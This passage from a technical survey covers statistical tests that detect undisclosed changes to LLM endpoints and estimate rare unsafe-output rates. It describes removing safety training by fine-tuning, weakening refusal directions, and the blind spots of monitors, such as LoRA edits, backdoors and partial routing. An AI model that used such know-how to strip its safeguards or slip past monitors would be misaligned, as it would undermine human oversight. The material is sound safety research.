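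For the main experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on unsafe answers. They saved ten checkpoints, or intermediate versions, of each model and used an automatic tool, Perspective API, to score the toxicity of the responses. With ε = 0, the test detected even the least altered Llama 3 checkpoints almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for checkpoints that had changed more.

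On unchanged models, the betting test's false positive rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 samples. But the experiment had only 24 repeats per model, and by the rule of three, even zero false alarms in 24 repeats would rule out only rates above about 12%. The proof therefore provides more assurance than the experiment. An ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, repeated after every batch, gave two false alarms in 24 repeats for two of the three models. That fits the theory, but the betting test's worst result was one in 24, so the difference is too small to be strong evidence.

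A second experiment comes closer to an accidental change. Richter and colleagues trained five copies of Llama 3 on unrelated tasks, such as mathematics, translation and describing data in words. All five became more toxic on average, and at the strictest tolerances the test detected all five in every repeat. One of these copies was the most toxic model in the comparison, more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

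Richter and colleagues suggest that the auditor choose ε based on an acceptable change. The value 0.0038 is the distance they measured after changing only Llama 3's sampling settings. For translation, they used the distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in the prompt. The test then detected a switch to Aya-23-8B, a much better translator, in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples.

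With larger models, the same approach produced a tolerance ε wide enough to hide a large difference. Aya-23-35B's translation score was 55% higher than Llama 3 70B's, but the test raised no alarm in 600 samples. Adding examples to the prompt had improved the Llama model almost as much, so the difference fell within the tolerance. The measured distances also kept growing as φ trained on more data, so an ε estimated from a small sample may be stricter than the auditor intended.

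The guarantee also requires fresh baseline responses. If an operator saved one response per prompt and compared every later run with the same set, φ could overfit to that set and eventually raise an alarm on an unchanged model. The operator therefore needs either access to the old model, which customers of an endpoint rarely have, or enough saved baseline responses to use each one only once.

Random errors in the scores are a smaller problem. When Richter and colleagues added noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more samples but eventually reached the same detection rate. They warn that the test isn't designed for highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which affect behavior only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. The test also needs a usable score for the behavior, and some behaviors, including deception, don't have one yet.

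### Comparing the text itself

A test that compares the text directly needs no behavior score. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and collected an average of ten 50-token continuations of each. They measured the similarity k of two continuations by counting the positions where both have the same token. If P and Q are the old and new distributions, the test statistic estimates

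MMD = E[k(P, P′)] + E[k(Q, Q′)] − 2 E[k(P, Q)]

where P′ and Q′ stand for second, independent continuations from the same model. MMD is short for maximum mean discrepancy. If the model hasn't changed, old and new continuations match each other as often as two old ones do, and the MMD is zero. Counting matching positions works better than looking for identical continuations, because a model rarely writes the same 50 tokens twice.

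With about 250 continuations from each model, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text). It was much weaker when the only change was storing the weights with 16 bits instead of 32. The test used only Wikipedia passages, but it detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code. A suite can therefore sometimes detect a change made for a purpose that its prompts don't cover.

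These results come from comparing tokens, but many endpoints return only plain text. When Gao and colleagues compared characters instead, the test's power for Llama 3.1 8B fell to 32% against watermarking and to 7% against 8-bit quantization, barely above the 5% expected by chance. The test still detected 4-bit quantization every time. It also detected every replacement by a different model, except within the Llama family, where its power was sometimes as low as about 75%.

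*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared measures of style, such as variety of vocabulary and emotional tone, in reviews, news stories and tweets written by models. These measures could tell several older OpenAI models apart. An alarm from this method at least indicates which feature of the writing changed, but the method needs far more text, and the study used 2,000 reviews from each OpenAI model.

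### Token probabilities and the TinyChange benchmark

Some endpoints return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer, and these reveal much more than one sampled word. The log-probability tracking method of 2025 sends the letter "x" several times and records only the first token's probabilities. For each of the n tokens that appear in the lists, it averages the log probability over the old replies (a_i) and the new ones (a′_i), and computes

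distance = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − a′_i|

A permutation test then shows whether the distance is larger than rounding noise would explain.

To compare this method with others, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, which contains 58 altered variants of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some variants, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. The changes increase in size by powers of two, starting from as little as one training step on one conversation. For fine-tuning, they used real conversations with GPT-4 to make the changes hard to detect.

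The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

| Method | AUC on TinyChange | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

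The uncertainty ranges of the first two AUCs overlap widely, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower cost. The costs assume one response per prompt each hour, although each test in the experiment compared ten old responses with ten new ones. Collecting ten new responses every hour would raise all the costs tenfold, bringing log-probability tracking to about $1.40 a year.

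The difference in sensitivity was clearest when Chauvin and colleagues removed weights from a model. Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.9 only after they removed half the weights, and the algebra questions only after they removed a sixteenth. Log-probability tracking reached it after they removed about one in a thousand, and it could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights only about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Richter and colleagues also used LoRA to remove safety training, but with a learning rate 200 times higher and 64 examples per step, so their models had probably changed far more.

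An AUC doesn't show how a test would perform at the false alarm rate an operator needs. To average one false alarm a year, an hourly test needs a significance level of 1 in 8,760. Some changes detectable at the 5% level would then go unnoticed for longer, unless the operator combined evidence from successive hours. Chauvin and colleagues suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

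Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned token probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describes a method called B3IT that needs only the answers. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output.

To see why ties help, suppose only two tokens are possible and the model's internal scores for them differ by g. At temperature T, the probability of the leading token is

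p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

If an update shifts g by a small amount δ, p changes by about p(1 − p)δ/T. The variance of a single answer is p(1 − p), so the squared ratio of signal to noise is

SNR² = [p(1 − p)δ/T]² / [p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)δ²/T²

With an exact tie, p is 1/2 and the ratio is δ²/(4T²), which grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly as exp(−g/T), faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general result for any number of tokens.

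If δ is 0.01, for example, the shift at temperature 1 changes a tied token's probability from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take hundreds of thousands of answers to detect reliably. At temperature 0.01, it changes the probability to 73%, and at 0.001 to almost 100%.

To find border inputs, the method sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. Rounding and changes in server load can make the model switch between tied answers. The method then records 50 baseline answers to each of five border inputs and collects three new answers to each at every check.

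The simplest rule raises an alarm when a token appears in only one of the two sets. If two tokens are equally likely, three new answers to a prompt will be identical a quarter of the time, so with five prompts, this rule would raise an alarm in 76% of checks on an unchanged model. In the experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged the difference in answer frequencies over the five prompts. Every one of the five prompts would produce three identical answers by chance in only about one in 1,000 checks.

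On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other method that uses only the models' answers reached 0.61 at the same cost. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87.

The method depends on a low temperature, so it loses its main advantage on endpoints such as GPT-6 Astra, which accepts no custom temperature. It can also fail if a provider hides the model's reasoning, because that hides the first token. Border inputs are also specific to a model, so the operator may have to search for new ones after a real change. If a prompt was a border input for one model, its odds of being one for a different model were only about 7% higher than those of other prompts.

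### Repeated fingerprints

Stability Monitor, the system of Leshin and colleagues, keeps the same prompts for every endpoint and after every change. Its 800 short responses per run form a fingerprint. The system converts each response into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text, and compares the new vectors x with the baseline vectors y for each prompt using the energy distance:

energy distance = 2 E|x − y| − E|x − x′| − E|y − y′|

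Here x′ and y′ are second, independent responses from the same fingerprints as x and y. Like the MMD, this distance measures how much more responses differ between the two sets than within them. Stability Monitor adds the distances for all prompts, calculates a p-value with a permutation test, and combines the p-values from successive runs into one measure of evidence. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

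Leshin and colleagues tested five kinds of change on a local server while the monitor took a fingerprint every hour. They replaced one model family with another, upgraded a model's version, switched the serving software, quantized a model to 8 bits, and lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The first four changes triggered an alarm at the next fingerprint. The temperature change took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect.

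Detection took a long time because the change was small. If a model is choosing between two tokens, a token with a 70% probability at temperature 0.7 has a probability of about 73% at 0.6. No single fingerprint gave enough evidence of this difference, but the sequential method detected it by combining evidence over 18 hours.

Leshin and colleagues report that the monitor was stable before each change and after each alarm, but they don't give a long-run false alarm rate. Every p-value in a series uses the same baseline fingerprint, so an unusual baseline would bias all of them in the same direction.

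In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test another fingerprinting method on much newer models. They ask a model to choose from a short list, such as numbers or colors, 50 times for each of five prompts. Models differ in how often they choose each option, so the frequencies help to identify them. The test covered 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. All 240 possible replacements of one model by another produced clearly stronger evidence of a change than unchanged models did.

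Miao and colleagues report that more than 99.5% of decisions were correct for four of the models. The unchanged model counts for only one sixteenth of this average, so the average alone is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 8%. The test's intended rate is 5%, which suits a single audit but is too high for daily use.

### How the designs compare

The studies used different models and changes, so the table is not a ranking. Costs for Chauvin and colleagues' two methods are based on the GPT-4.1 prices they used.

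| Test | Access needed | Size and cost of one check | Example of a small change detected | Sequential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral shift auditing | Text and a behavior score | Up to 2,000 pairs of scored responses | Least altered checkpoints of safety-removing training, almost 80% of the time | Yes, from prompt to prompt |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | About 250 continuations, under $1 | 42 steps of fine-tuning, more than half the time | No |
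| Log-probability tracking | Token probabilities | 10 one-token replies, about $0.0002 | One step of fine-tuning | No |
| B3IT | Text at a very low temperature | 15 one-token replies, about $0.0003 | One step of fine-tuning, AUC 0.87 | No |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 short replies | Temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, after 18 runs | Yes, from run to run |
| Test of Miao and colleagues | Text | 250 short replies, $0.003 to $0.048 | Replacement by a model of the same family | No |

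To use a test that isn't sequential for continuous monitoring, an operator has to add a rule for combining its results over time. For example, the operator could run a CUSUM on the daily distance from log-probability tracking. The betting test is sequential, but only within one comparison of two versions. An operator who started a new test every day, each with a 5% limit on false alarms, would still get some, though usually fewer than one every 20 days.

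### Detecting a change without knowing whether it matters

The most sensitive tests reveal the least about safety. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning on an ordinary conversation, but such a step would rarely make a model noticeably more dangerous. The model's reply to the prompt "x" also gives no information about how it would answer a request for a weapon.

Larger distances don't necessarily mean more harm either. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between versions of Llama models with the difference in their accuracy on a programming test, and found that the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy difference. In one pair with a large MMD, both versions failed almost every task, one by writing incorrect code and the other by writing nonsense.

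A test of a chosen behavior gives a more useful answer, but takes longer. Richter and colleagues needed hundreds to thousands of responses to detect changes in toxicity, which they could measure on every response. For an unsafe behavior that occurs once in 10,000 responses, most scores would be the same before and after the change, so a test would need far more responses.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on monitoring automated risk decisions, similarly distinguishes tests for harmful shifts from tests for any shift. It notes that a harmless shift should not trigger a costly intervention. A test for any shift can still be useful if its alarm triggers only a closer look.

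### Using a cheap test to trigger a larger suite

Chauvin and colleagues recommend using log-probability tracking as a frequent check that leads to deeper investigation. Richter and colleagues propose their test as a screening step before full evaluations. An operator could combine the two by checking every hour for any change, testing the most important behaviors after an alarm, and running a full evaluation only if one of those behaviors has shifted.

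In the example suite, which collects 1,000 responses a day, the CUSUM takes about 14 days to detect a rise in the unsafe rate from 1% to 1.3%. If a change test raises an alarm on the first day and the operator immediately collects 20,000 more responses, comparing them with a baseline of 30,000 gives about a 94% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% level, possibly on the same day. This takes as many responses as 20 days of ordinary monitoring, but the operator needs them only after an alarm.

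False alarms also matter less under this arrangement. If the change test raises four alarms a year and none of the changes affects safety, a follow-up test at the 5% level would wrongly report a rise about once every five years. The operator could therefore set a lower threshold for the change test than for an alarm that leads directly to a complaint to the provider.

If the change test detects no change for 300 days, the operator has some reason to pool all 300,000 responses from the suite. If none of them were unsafe, the upper bound on the unsafe rate for the suite's prompts would be about 1 in 100,000. Pooling is justified only to the extent that the test can detect the changes that matter.

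The follow-up suite should include more than the usual prompts. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one, and inspecting any request whose outcome changes, since the new outcome may be better.

A change test that checks only the first token after "x" can't entirely replace the regular suite. If a provider weakens a filter that acts only on questions about weapons, or adds a system prompt that affects only political topics, that token's probabilities might stay exactly the same, and the test would never trigger the large suite. Running a smaller behavioral suite on a regular schedule covers some of these cases, although it will detect small changes more slowly.

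### How well the experiments represent real updates

TinyChange includes models of up to 8 billion parameters (9 billion in the extended version). The largest model that Leshin and colleagues name in their tests has 14 billion, and Gao and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion. The mathematics of border inputs doesn't depend on a model's size, and Miao and colleagues show that short replies can distinguish some of the newest commercial models. But replacing a whole model is a much larger change than one training step, so their results don't show that the extreme sensitivity measured on small models carries over to large ones.

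The artificial edits in TinyChange differ from real updates. A provider that retrains a model will usually take far more than one training step, which should make the change easier to detect than the smallest ones in TinyChange. Few providers would add random noise to a model's weights, and TinyChange contains no altered system prompts, safety filters or routing rules. A method's average AUC on TinyChange depends on the mix of edits that Chauvin and colleagues chose, so it doesn't estimate the share of real updates that the method would detect.

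Most experiments also change the whole service at once. If only 16% of requests reach the altered model, as in the routing error described earlier, the difference between the old and new distributions shrinks to 16% of its full size. A test then needs about 39 times as many responses. Miao and colleagues propose estimating the share π of redirected requests by modeling the answers as a mixture:

mixture = (1 − π) × old distribution + π × new distribution

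In simulations, the estimate became more accurate with more responses. The method requires a fingerprint of the replacement model, which an operator won't have if that model is new.

Laboratory conditions probably make false alarms look rarer than they are in live use. Chauvin and colleagues imitated other customers' traffic by mixing each set of 16 test prompts with 48 random ones, but a commercial service may also send requests to different kinds of hardware. Miao and colleagues found that minor changes to settings could trigger their test on some models even though the models themselves had not changed. An operator should therefore set the alarm threshold from several weeks of results on the actual endpoint, and use the published experiments mainly to decide which tests to try.

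## Experiments on estimating very rare behaviors

If an unsafe behavior is rare enough, a model can become much more dangerous without giving any unsafe responses in the suite. Several research groups have therefore tried to estimate rates that are too low to find by counting unsafe responses. They measure something they can observe, such as the probability of an unsafe answer that the model didn't give, and infer the rate of the rare behavior from it.

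*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) starts with the simple case of estimating how often random inputs lead small models to output one particular token, when the models always choose the most likely next token. If the true rate is far below 1 in n, a test with n inputs almost always counts zero, so it can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton compared two alternatives. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the search. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and estimates the rate from its tail. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

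### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues base their forecast on each prompt's elicitation probability, its chance of drawing an unsafe response. Even when every response in a test is safe, some prompts come closer to an unsafe one than others. The forecast takes five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
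3. Take the ten highest scores and note, for each, the share S of test prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is a straight line on this scale.

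Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Using ten times as many prompts shrinks the exponent from −6 to −4, or by a third. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks the remaining exponent by a third. The forecast is therefore 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts, and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000.

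To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 prompts asking about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The largest extrapolation was to 900 times as many prompts as were tested. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

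On average, the forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores missed by 2.4. Of the forecasts, 72% came within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests reduced the mean error, from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten.

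In most of these experiments, p was the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. This can be computed in a single pass if the model returns token probabilities, but the same information can be worded in many other ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a key term anywhere in the response. The forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in the test would remain the highest. The test excluded topics on which any of 100 trial prompts succeeded at least half the time. It required at least a million responses per topic, which the example suite would take almost three years to collect.

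### Why these forecasts err

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the error of this method into three main parts:

forecast − highest actual score ≈ T + C − G

T is noise from the random choice of test prompts. When forecasts are based on the ten highest scores, this noise makes them too high on average. For a tail as steep as the one in the example above, the forecast for 10,000 prompts would typically be about two and a half times too high. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, an ICML 2026 paper with the same analysis, calls this the safety-favorable direction. The bias is also consistent with the experiments of Jones and colleagues, where only 34% of forecasts of the highest risk were too low.

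C depends on whether the tail follows a straight line. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line and too low if they rise faster.

G is the error from a rare, dangerous kind of prompt that is missing from the test, so it can only make the forecast too low. If such prompts make up a share ε of use, the chance that a test of m prompts contains none while a deployment of N prompts contains at least one is

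(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

For ε = 1 in 10,000, m = 1,000 and N = 100,000, this is 90%. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits them, so extrapolation doesn't solve the coverage problem described earlier.

Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates on real prompts too. For each of 85,601 user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, they measured the probability that each of eleven models would begin its response with an offensive word. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size with the largest error, it was too low by a factor of between 5 and 246, depending on the model. Reporting only the worst size makes these factors look larger. The forecasts also used only 44 test prompts, so a suite of 1,000 would probably do better.

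The direction of the error is hard to predict. With a similar score and deployment sets ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was too low when made from 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high from 5,000 and much too high from 25,000, so no fixed correction would have worked for all three.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. Only a developer can do this. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk.

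*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that overestimates cause false alarms and misdirect auditing effort, while underestimates hide real failures. It proposes grading estimates by a rule that reflects both kinds of harm. For a monitor, how much weight each kind should get depends on what happens after an alarm.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

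An operator who can alter a copy of the model can make the rare behavior common and then correct for the alteration. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling in this way to the responses to a single prompt. If the original model gives response x with probability p(x) and the less safe copy gives it with probability q(x), the estimated unsafe rate from k responses of the copy is

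estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. Suppose 200 of 500 responses from the copy are unsafe, and the original model would have given each of them with 0.0005 times the copy's probability. The estimate is 200 × 0.0005 / 500, or 2 in 10,000. Five hundred responses from the original model would have a 90% chance of containing no unsafe response at all.

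Angell and colleagues make the copy by weakening a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with refusals. They then keep the copy close to the original, for example by letting it write only the first tokens of a response and having the original write the rest. They tested five open models of at most 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate rates around 1 in 10,000.

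When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful response. With plain sampling, 74% drew at least one in 10,000 tries per request.

The estimates also varied widely with wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful responses was about 1 in a million, but one of 25 paraphrases raised it to 19%. Plain sampling confirmed the general pattern. In a sample of 100 requests, the share that drew a harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B within 100 tries rose from 11% to 61% with the worst paraphrase. One prompt's score is therefore a poor guide to the risk of a whole topic, though an operator can still compare that score over time.

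The lowest estimates are much less certain. Angell and colleagues checked their results against 10,000 plain responses per request and excluded requests where none of those responses was harmful. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about rates far below 1 in 10,000, where the method would be most useful.

Importance sampling is correct on average, but the single estimate an operator sees can be badly wrong when the copy misbehaves in a different way from the original. Suppose the original gives unsafe answer A once in a million responses and unsafe answer B nine times in a million, while the copy gives A half the time and B once in 100,000. Among 500 responses from the copy, B will almost certainly be missing, and the estimate will be about 1 in a million instead of the true 10 in a million. If B does appear, the estimate will be about 180 times too high.

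Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They train the copy to produce the event often, penalize it for moving too far from the original, and need no examples of the event to start. They tested more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 responses per estimate from GPT-2, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. The models had at most 2.6 billion parameters. The events behind the 800-fold figure were appearances of particular tokens, which a program can check exactly, whereas harm is harder to define and grade.

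*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the original model instead of an altered copy. The method generates many responses at once, pauses at intervals, copies the partial responses that look most likely to end badly and drops some of the others. Suppose 2 of 100 partial responses look dangerous, and each carries a weight of 0.01. The method might replace these two with 50 copies that weigh 0.0004 each and reduce the other 98 responses to 50 that weigh 0.0196 each. If one of the copies ends in an unsafe response, it adds 0.0004 to the estimated rate.

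Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased no matter how well the method picks out dangerous beginnings, though poor choices make it noisier. The same responses can also give an unbiased estimate for a new definition of the event, so an operator who changes the grading rule can reuse them.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Logit Path Extrapolation, a method from 2026, also uses a less safety-trained variant but creates a series of models between the two. At each token, it mixes the logits, the internal scores from which a model calculates token probabilities:

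mixed logits = α × original + (1 − α) × variant

The mixed model is the variant at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. The method measures how often the mixed model complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common enough to count, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate and extends it to α = 1. If compliance falls from 50% at α = 0.5 to 5% at 0.6 and 0.5% at 0.7, the line predicts a rate of 5 in a million for the original model.

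The test used Qwen 3 4B and a version with its refusals removed. From 200 harmful requests, the developers kept those that had drawn no compliant responses in 100 samples. The task was to tell which of these would draw at least one compliant response in 100,000. Logit Path Extrapolation did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer rollouts (sampled responses). It also did better than a basic form of importance sampling that lacked the adjustments Angell and colleagues use.

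This result shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but not that its estimated rates are accurate. The straight line was observed in one small model, and no theory guarantees it for others. It can also mislead, as importance sampling can, if the variant rarely gives the original's typical unsafe answer.

| Method | Access needed | Main reported result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
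| Forecast of Jones and colleagues | Token probabilities, or many responses per prompt | Forecasts for up to 900 times as many prompts | The tail is straight and the test includes the riskiest kinds of prompt |
| Importance sampling of Angell and colleagues | Model weights | 10 to 20 times fewer responses | The copy gives the same kinds of unsafe answer as the original |
| Iterative Unalignment of Yang and colleagues | Model weights and training | Over 800 times as efficient for some events rarer than 1 in 10 million | The training finds all the common routes to the event |
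| Logit Path Extrapolation | Logits of both models | Up to 30 times fewer responses | Log compliance stays linear up to the original model |

### Putting a continuous score on a control chart

All these methods give each prompt a continuous score, which can change before any unsafe response appears. Using these scores in a recurring suite could make detection delays much shorter. Suppose an operator runs 200 prompts a day, each with an elicitation probability p near 1 in a million, and can estimate each log₁₀ p with a standard deviation of 1, or one order of magnitude. If the errors are independent, the average estimate of log₁₀ p over the suite has a standard deviation of 1/√200, or about 0.07. A tenfold rise in p on every prompt raises this average by 1, or about 14 standard deviations, so the operator would detect it in a single run.

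The charts described earlier can then detect much smaller changes. For an average x_t with baseline mean μ and standard deviation σ, a CUSUM tuned to a rise of d is

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + d(x_t − μ − d/2)/σ²)

The information per run is d²/(2σ²). For d = 0.1, a 26% increase in every prompt's unsafe rate, the information is 1.0, so with h = 5.9 the delay is about 6 days. An EWMA with λ = 0.2 and three-sigma limits would also take about 6 days. Counting unsafe responses would take 42 years to detect even a doubling of the unsafe rate.

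An average score is poor at detecting a change that affects only a few prompts. If one prompt's unsafe rate jumps from 1 in a million to 1 in 10, the average moves by only 0.025, about a third of a standard deviation. But five responses a day to that prompt would probably include an unsafe one within two or three days. The operator can run one chart to detect broad shifts in the scores and another to track the count of unsafe responses.

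The compute needed for each run depends on how the operator obtains the scores. Importance sampling with 500 responses for each of 200 prompts takes 100,000 responses per run, 100 times as many as the example suite. Measuring the probability of a fixed sentence takes only one request per prompt, but the score then depends on that exact wording.

A drift chart can use inaccurate rates if the error is constant, because the baseline has the same error. But the score must follow the true rate as the model changes, and this is the least tested part of the idea. Jones and colleagues say that their method extends naturally to monitoring, with the highest elicitation probability as a real-time warning, but they didn't test it on a model that changed. Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Logit Path Extrapolation all estimated rates for fixed models.

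An update could make the score a less reliable measure of the behavior. If the model learns to phrase a dangerous answer differently, it might give a lower probability to the fixed sentence while becoming more likely to give such answers. A less safe copy built from the old model might rarely produce the new model's failures, so importance sampling would tend to miss them. Rebuilding the copy after each update would help, but then a jump in the score could come from the new copy instead of the model.

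Schwarzer and Niekum provide some indirect evidence. In twelve runs, they fine-tuned models to avoid offensive first words and then repeated the forecast. The forecast's error grew in four runs and shrank in the others. However, the training also damaged the models' ordinary replies, so these runs may not resemble a normal update. They also prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by common overall measures and still differ by any amount in the far tail, so a stable average score doesn't show that the worst cases are stable.

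In another experiment, they told a model to keep a password secret and scored each prompt by the probability that the first token of the reply was the password. When they sampled 8,064 longer replies from one model before any fine-tuning, 388 revealed the password, 170 of them only after the first token. An update that shifted more leaks to later in the reply could lower the score without making the model any safer.

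An operator with access to the weights could test the link between the score and the rate of unsafe behavior. Weakening the refusal direction in small steps produces a series of models in which unsafe behavior goes from rare to common. Where it is frequent enough to count, the operator can check whether the score rises with the rate. The test should also include fine-tuned and quantized versions, because weakening the refusal direction is only one way to change a model.

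Most customers can't use these methods, because a commercial endpoint doesn't give them the weights and often doesn't return token probabilities, but they can still sample repeatedly. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates the risk over many attempts from a smaller number of attempts, by assuming that unsafe rates vary between prompts according to a beta distribution. With parameters of 0.1 and 9.9, which give an average rate of 1%, about 22% of prompts would produce at least one unsafe response in 100 tries, compared with 63% if every prompt had the same rate. This method relies on unsafe responses that have already occurred, so it gives no earlier warning than counting them.

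A grader that scores partial compliance might reveal drift that a count of harmful responses misses. Angell and colleagues used a grader that gives scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted a response as harmful only if it scored at least 0.75. A customer who charted the average score instead would see a shift from firm refusals to partial answers even if no response reached 0.75. It is unknown whether such a shift usually comes before fully harmful answers, so a rise in the average score is a reason to run a larger test, not evidence that the rare behavior has become more common.

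## Trackers of live services and incidents that tests missed

Several groups run tests like these on commercial endpoints around the clock. Their records show how often endpoints seem to change and how easily a tracker can raise false alarms. Only the providers know for certain when a live service has changed, so we can't tell from the records what share of changes the trackers catch.

### How often endpoints seem to change

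Chauvin and colleagues ran log-probability tracking every hour on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They had no independent record of real changes, so they chose a very strict alarm rule. It compares the latest 24 results with the 24 before them, and raises an alarm only if the distance is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

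| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Total observation, in endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
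| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

OpenAI's zero is stronger evidence of stability than Hyperbolic's. If OpenAI's endpoints changed at the overall rate of 0.86 times a year, the chance of seeing no change in 6.9 endpoint-years would be about 0.3%, so they are probably more stable than average. By the rule of three, though, their true rate could be as high as 0.43 changes a year. Hyperbolic's zero means little, because an average provider would have a one in five chance of the same result.

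Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, only partly because they made up most of the sample. xAI, OpenAI and Azure together had about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year, compared with 1.1 at the other seven providers.

The count probably leaves out many small or slow changes. The rule only compares results from one day to the next, and a change spread over several weeks would barely affect that difference. Some of the flagged changes may also be trivial. In one case at Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens).

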